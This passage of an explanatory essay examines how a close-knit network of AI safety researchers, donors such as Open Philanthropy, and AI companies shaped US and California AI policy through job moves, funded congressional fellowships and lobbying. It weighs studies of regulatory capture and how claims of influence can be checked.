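Leung, one of the paper's main writers, worked at GovAI, a think tank, and then at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. O'Keefe led the windfall clause paper at what is now GovAI before he worked at OpenAI, and later left for the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit. Brundage left OpenAI to found AVERI, the auditing nonprofit. Anderljung stayed at GovAI but also became a vice-chair of the group that wrote part of the EU's Code of Practice.

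The same thing happened faster with Carnegie's November 2026 guide to SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues list 18 people as lead writer, members of the writing group or advisers. According to the footnotes, six of them had changed employers since doing some or all of the work.

| Contributor | Employer during the work | Employer by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
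| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Cuéllar had also co-led the 2025 expert report that recommended "trust but verify", and Anthropic must comply with the law that followed. Chen contributed to a guide that discusses how officials should sort through California's incident reports, then joined the office that receives them. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

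None of this shows that anyone changed their advice to get a job. California had passed SB 53 before the guide came out, and the office probably benefits from hiring someone who has thought about its new duties. The footnotes also disclose the moves, which is more than many reports do. But they don't include the date each person began talking to the new employer, which would matter most to anyone worried about a conflict of interest.

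Officials also move out of government. Most of President Biden's senior AI staff went on to universities and think tanks, while some joined the AI industry, according to Pirate Wires.

### A shared donor

Sixteen of the paper's authors had no post at an AI company, and five of those 16 had posts at GovAI or CNAS. Open Philanthropy funded both organizations, as well as CSET, RAND and several other groups. An official who heard similar advice from several of these groups might have thought they had reached it independently.

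Open Philanthropy, the donor, also had ties to the developers. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 investigation for Politico, examined these ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. One of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was a trustee of the body that helps to oversee Anthropic. Ted Cruz's letter for the Senate Commerce Committee adds that Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time at RAND, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

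Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, which gave Open Philanthropy no shares, and that the staff member on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND and CSET both told Politico that donors did not control their findings.

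These replies address concerns about personal enrichment better than concerns about influence. A donor who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe and stands to gain nothing can still decide which worries have well-paid experts behind them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect existing harms such as bias and misinformation.

The Politico investigation also found that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson explained that the plan was not yet final. Alstott was circulating the plan a month before Altman's testimony on licensing and three months before *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the order in which proposals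 became public is weak evidence of who first put the idea to Congress.

### Fellows in government

A law from 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three worked on AI or biosecurity in the offices of the senators leading AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI.

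Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals, did not test applicants' beliefs about long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing them. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This approach was not quite neutral, though it did not amount to a test of belief.

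The senators' offices stressed that elected members made the decisions. Martin Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised his fellow, and Todd Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Politico's second investigation, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), appeared in December and covered funding from the companies themselves. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had dinner that July with the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and suggested a group of AI fellows. Within a few months the association had placed six fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid about 35% of the cost, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Two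 of the six joined the offices of Heinrich and Mike Rounds, which already had Horizon fellows.

Mundie said the idea was entirely his own, and OpenAI said he had not acted for the company. The association said the companies had no say in who got the jobs or where those people were placed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, criticised both programmes, arguing that nobody should work on legislation in which the organisation paying their salary has an interest.

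The practice was not new in AI policy. Winters (2022) recounts in *Playing Both Sides* that the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. The government sometimes reimburses the outside employer. When the White House borrowed Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET, the university kept paying him and the government refunded it every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and that Presidents Biden and Trump had both hired AI experts in this way.

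### Expertise, a close network or capture

Supporters of the fellowships say they fill a gap in Congress's technical expertise, and there is little doubt that the gap exists. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Travis Moore, who founded the fellowship programme TechCongress, told Bordelon that as a congressional aide he once had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could. About two-thirds of his fellows want to stay in Congress, but just under a third can, and the rest take their knowledge with them when they leave. A policy brief from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, makes a similar case about regulators, who can't match private salaries. It says that borrowing staff builds expertise but raises worries about people moving between industry and government.

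The gap explains why officials accepted help, but not why so much of it came from people with the same concerns. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had become one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they argue that members' jobs across industry, universities and policy groups keep the community's ideas in the global debate.

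The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued in the issue's introduction that a small group of industrialists seemed to limit what computer scientists could say in mainstream publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The study describes how one community works but does not trace its effect on any law. It also doesn't examine rival communities in depth, so it can't show whether this one is unusually close-knit.

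Members of the network sometimes disagree. In June 2023 Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", while Matheny and Altman supported it. Donors also tend to fund people who already agree with them, so when a recipient expresses an opinion that suits the donor, the grant may not have changed the recipient's mind.

A harsher interpretation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself warned of this and suggested that regulators consult a wide range of groups, rely on independent experts, rotate staff between roles, and make former officials wait before working for the companies they had regulated. The basic difficulty, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is that officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

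The most useful evidence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They defined capture as industry influence that results in policy against the public interest, so a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule does not count as an example. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States.

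| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. Their concerns differed from much of the public argument in 2023, when critics such as Raji said that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the rules would burden those companies most and spare smaller ones.

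The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which critics consider part of the network. Still, later events fit the interviewees' fears fairly well. Congress has not required licences, and California's legislators replaced SB 1047 with a much weaker law after the industry fought the bill. Companies also did not need friendly think tanks to get their way. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that in May 2026 David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade President Trump not to sign an AI order.

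Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), went further and called capture an emergency. They listed 27 ways in which companies influence or escape regulation, then searched 100 news articles by hand and found 249 instances. The most common were trying to shape the debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and avoiding existing laws or disputing how to interpret them. This is good evidence that companies use many tactics, but it doesn't show how often the tactics work, and they acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture. Newspapers are also more likely to report a company fighting a rule than one obeying it.

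The shared network is probably the main reason the proposals looked alike and concentrated on catastrophic risks, while company pressure better explains why some of their stricter parts disappeared. These influences are hard to separate for if-then commitments. Some of the interviewees feared that companies would use voluntary policies like Anthropic's to set the agenda for regulation, but METR and Karnofsky had pitched the idea to the companies first. Karnofsky then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy that dropped its general promise to pause.

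### Checking claims of influence

Nonprofits have a reason to claim credit, because they need to impress donors. Officials often know best whether advice mattered, but they have a reason to say that they made up their own minds. Neither side's account is enough, so it helps to have a document that an outsider can read.

Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Their lead writer helped write the report behind California's approach, so he has an interest in its success, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the laws. Both states use California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, and New York's governor opened negotiations over her state's final law with a near-copy of SB 53.

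At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Other reporting supports the claim about the executive order, which RAND staff helped draft. The claim about export controls is much harder to confirm, because "informed" could mean that RAND supplied a clause or that one official read a memo. Drafts from before and after RAND's advice might show which, but not whether the government would have adopted the same controls without it.

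A claim can be accurate without being evidence of influence. Founders Pledge says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme stayed in policy or public service. An outsider could check that against the public list of fellows, but it would not show that any of them had changed a law.
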